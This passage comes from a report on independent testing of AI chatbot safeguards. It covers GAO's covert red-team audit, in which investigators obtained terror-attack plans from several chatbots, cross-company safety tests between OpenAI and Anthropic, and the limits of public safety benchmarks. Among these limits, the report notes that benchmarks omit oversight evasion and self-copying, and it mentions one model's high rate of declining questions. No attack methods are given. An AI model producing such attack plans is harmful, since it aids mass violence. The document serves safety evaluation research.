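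According to MeriTalk, GAO accepted three further limits that Anthropic raised: the tests described one moment, were too few for statistical significance, and could not be used to rank the products. The small number of tests is a severe limit, because GAO ran only one per product. For one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The tests show that a person could get past each product's safeguards in under 12 hours, but they provide almost no information about how often other people would succeed.

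Proof that a model can give dangerous help is still useful when the harm could be a bomb in a crowd. GAO's test also shows how little an average score can mean. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company, discussing more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency, said a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and a further share something less harmful than the investigators wanted. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and considered three of them to have fallen short of its policies, a rate of less than 1% that would look excellent on a benchmark.

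OpenAI later reran the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them, including those behind the three faulty responses. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, using prompts it had already seen. A new investigator would adapt to the refusals, as GAO's did in the spring. Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also said their products had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI added that it treats paid American accounts as less risky than free or foreign ones, so its safeguards might have been stricter with a different customer.

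#### What secrecy gained and lost

| | GAO's covert tests | The joint safeguard tests of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer knew | Nothing until afterwards | Who was testing, when and for what |
| What the testers attacked | The product on sale | Prototypes and released products |
| What the testers could see | The chatbot's answers | Designs, and the filters' scores or reasoning |
| Bans on suspicious accounts | In force | Switched off at OpenAI |
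| How the developer learned of flaws | Discussions and a draft report months later | Detailed reports, with meetings in between |

Because the audit was covert, it could test whether a company would notice and ban an attacker it was not expecting, a question the joint tests left open. OpenAI's earlier evidence on this came from an exercise on its own red-teamers. IBTimes UK reports that only one company suspended an investigator's account, and only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or faults.

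Four accounts are too few to estimate how often companies catch attackers. The comparison with OpenAI's exercise is also inexact, because GAO has not revealed which product the suspended account was for, and ChatGPT's protections against biological misuse may be much stricter than those against bombs. Still, no partnership could have produced this evidence, because the company had to be unaware of the test.

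But GAO's secrecy made the flaws harder to fix. GAO ran its tests in the spring and withheld its prompts and methods from the public so that nobody could copy them. In October, Anthropic was still asking for enough detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI had fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. An investigator could combine secrecy with quick repairs by attacking in secret and then privately handing over the full record the next morning. Security testers of ordinary software often work this way.

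GAO's tests may influence Congress more than they influence the companies. Hassan, who was due to take over the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027, promised that one of its first hearings would be on AI and said she would look into requiring stricter safety tests. GAO made no recommendations, because it normally addresses them to public agencies and these products belong to private firms.

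### Tests between competitors

Developers can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with certain safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions meant to provoke false statements, while its own reasoning models answered more often and were wrong more often. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did.

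A competitor has skills that most governments have to recruit for, because it has trained similar models and knows where they tend to go wrong. It also has no reason to be gentle. It might even be too harsh, since each company gains if the other looks careless, though each also knows that the other is writing a report about it. A greater weakness is that both companies chose to test how their rival's models behaved, and neither brought classified knowledge of weapons or attackers. Exchanging tests will not reveal a danger that both companies overlook.

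Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the exchange as an example of "cross-red teaming" and argues that testing across companies can reveal each company's blind spots. He focuses on competition law, which may deter companies from doing more of this testing. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, fix prices, divide markets or share sensitive commercial information. Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that companies needed guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

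The risk differs by activity. If two companies agreed to pause development when a model failed a test, a court might see this as an agreement to restrict output. Testing a rival's public model looks much safer. But the exchange becomes more useful as the companies reveal more about unreleased products, and that information is commercially sensitive. Felstead proposes guidance from regulators and legal protection for approved safety work. His argument does not depend on prosecution being likely, because a company's lawyers may advise against a joint test even if the risk is small.

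A government tester avoids much of this difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic could each show confidential designs to CAISI and UK AISI without showing them to each other, and the testers could reuse a method of attack from one company at the next. This advantage comes from working with competing companies and has little to do with state secrets, and an independent non-profit with enough trust could have it too. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, already has an arrangement for sharing safety information, but it has published very little about how the arrangement works.

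Felstead quotes a European regulation on joint research between competitors, according to which cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. By that standard, a weapons laboratory is a more natural partner for an AI developer than another AI developer is.

### Published benchmarks as a substitute

The cheapest independent test is a public benchmark, which anyone can run without a contract or security clearance. Three recent studies examined how much other testing these benchmarks can replace.

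#### What the questions cover

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared the questions in popular benchmarks with the list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice. They selected five of the benchmarks used in technical documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They developed their method using 597 questions labelled by human experts, then had a language model assign each of the six benchmarks' 194,955 questions to the Code's categories.

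On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The other items on the EU's list accounted for the remaining 7%. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The zeros depend on which benchmarks the study included. Of its questions, 89% come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias. Neither was designed to detect a model that copies itself. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding tests as having little direct relevance to safety, although the ability to write code matters for both cyber attacks and automated research. The final six benchmarks also omit SecureBio's biology test, which they found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. The study therefore shows that a developer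 could not meet the Code with general exam-style benchmarks. Tests for the neglected dangers may still exist outside its sample, and UK AISI's cyber ranges test for one of them.

The gap does support one argument for public involvement. Developers use exam-style benchmarks because good scores help sell a model. Few customers choose a chatbot based on whether it can escape supervision, so the demand for tests of that ability has to come from somebody else.

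#### Whether companies use them

Even the people who build safety benchmarks may not rely on them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of these people, four of them then working in industry, for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Several did not know whether anybody had used their benchmarks. Those in industry said they based product decisions on red teaming, records of real use and user complaints rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks for public relations.

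Five people recruited through personal contacts and social media cannot represent a profession, and their subjects were mental health, bias, well-being and similar matters, not weapons or hacking. Their account still helps show where the best evidence is. If companies learn most from records of real use, an outsider with a public benchmark is relying on the evidence companies consider least useful. A partner might see some of those records, though Anthropic's reluctance to show users' conversations to a nuclear agency suggests that access would be limited.

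The interviews are also relevant to who should decide what counts as harm. A participant who worked on mental health described several rounds of training and discussion before clinical experts agreed on which answers were harmful. Experts may agree more easily on whether a set of instructions would produce a working explosive. Government testers may have focused on a few severe dangers partly for political reasons, but answers about those dangers are also among the easier ones to grade.

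#### Whether the scores are stable

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five automated safety benchmarks on 26 small open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), for a total of 741,312 evaluations. On four of the benchmarks, answers scored 1 if safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous. One of these four produced probabilities, which the researchers converted to this scale. The fifth benchmark, BBQ, has multiple-choice answers.

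Ambiguous scores were the most common, especially on long and complicated requests. Small models often gave irrelevant or incoherent answers that neither helped nor refused, so the models' ranking depended on how the researchers treated those answers. For example, a hypothetical model A gives 60 safe answers and 40 harmful ones, while model B gives 20 safe, 10 harmful and 70 ambiguous ones. Model B ranks as safer if ambiguous answers count as safe, but less safe if they count as harmful.

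| Treatment of ambiguous answers | Model A | Model B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as half safe | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Leave out | 0.60 | 0.67 | B |
| Count as safe | 0.60 | 0.90 | B |
| Count as harmful | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |

Both models are the same in each row. Model B mostly fails to understand the question, and a benchmark can count that as safety. On one benchmark, smaller versions of GPT-2 scored as safer than larger ones.

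Formatting also caused problems. One model scored close to zero on BBQ because its replies began with words such as "Okay" instead of the letter of an answer. Staff worked around o1's formatting mistakes, but an automated pipeline that nobody monitors would simply report the low score.

Shaik and colleagues studied models far smaller than those the institutes test, and leading models rarely write gibberish. But testers can still mistake weakness for safety if they fail to draw out a strong model's full abilities.

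### A direct comparison

Testing the same model twice with equal time and tools, once by the developer alone and once jointly, would show how much a partnership adds. None of the work described above does this. In the nearest case, UK AISI succeeded against GPT-5 where the private firm FAR.AI found only a partial weakness, but the two teams had very different access.

A better study could use planted faults. Engineers would build known weaknesses into a copy of a safeguard, and two teams of similar skill would look for them, one from the company and one that combined company and government staff. Suppose that the company's team would find half of the weaknesses and the joint team 70%. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for those two rates and *p̄* for their average, the usual formula gives the number of weaknesses that each team must search for if the study is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

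*n* ≈ [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 93

A study of this size is possible only if several developers pool their systems, because planting 93 weaknesses in a single safeguard would leave little of it to test. Fewer might be enough if both teams searched for the same weaknesses. The planted weaknesses would also have to resemble real ones, and the people best able to design realistic ones would otherwise be on the teams.

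Researchers could instead count the serious flaws that outsiders report after release, and compare models that had a joint test beforehand with models that had not. The data would cost much less, but governments ask first for the models that worry them most, and outsiders attack famous models harder, so joint testing could appear to make products worse. Anthropic decided not to give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI in the same month that OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra. This provides one model for each side of the comparison, but they come from different companies and have different safeguards. A request from the White House may be why Mythos 5.1 went untested, which would at least be a reason unrelated to the quality of its safeguards.
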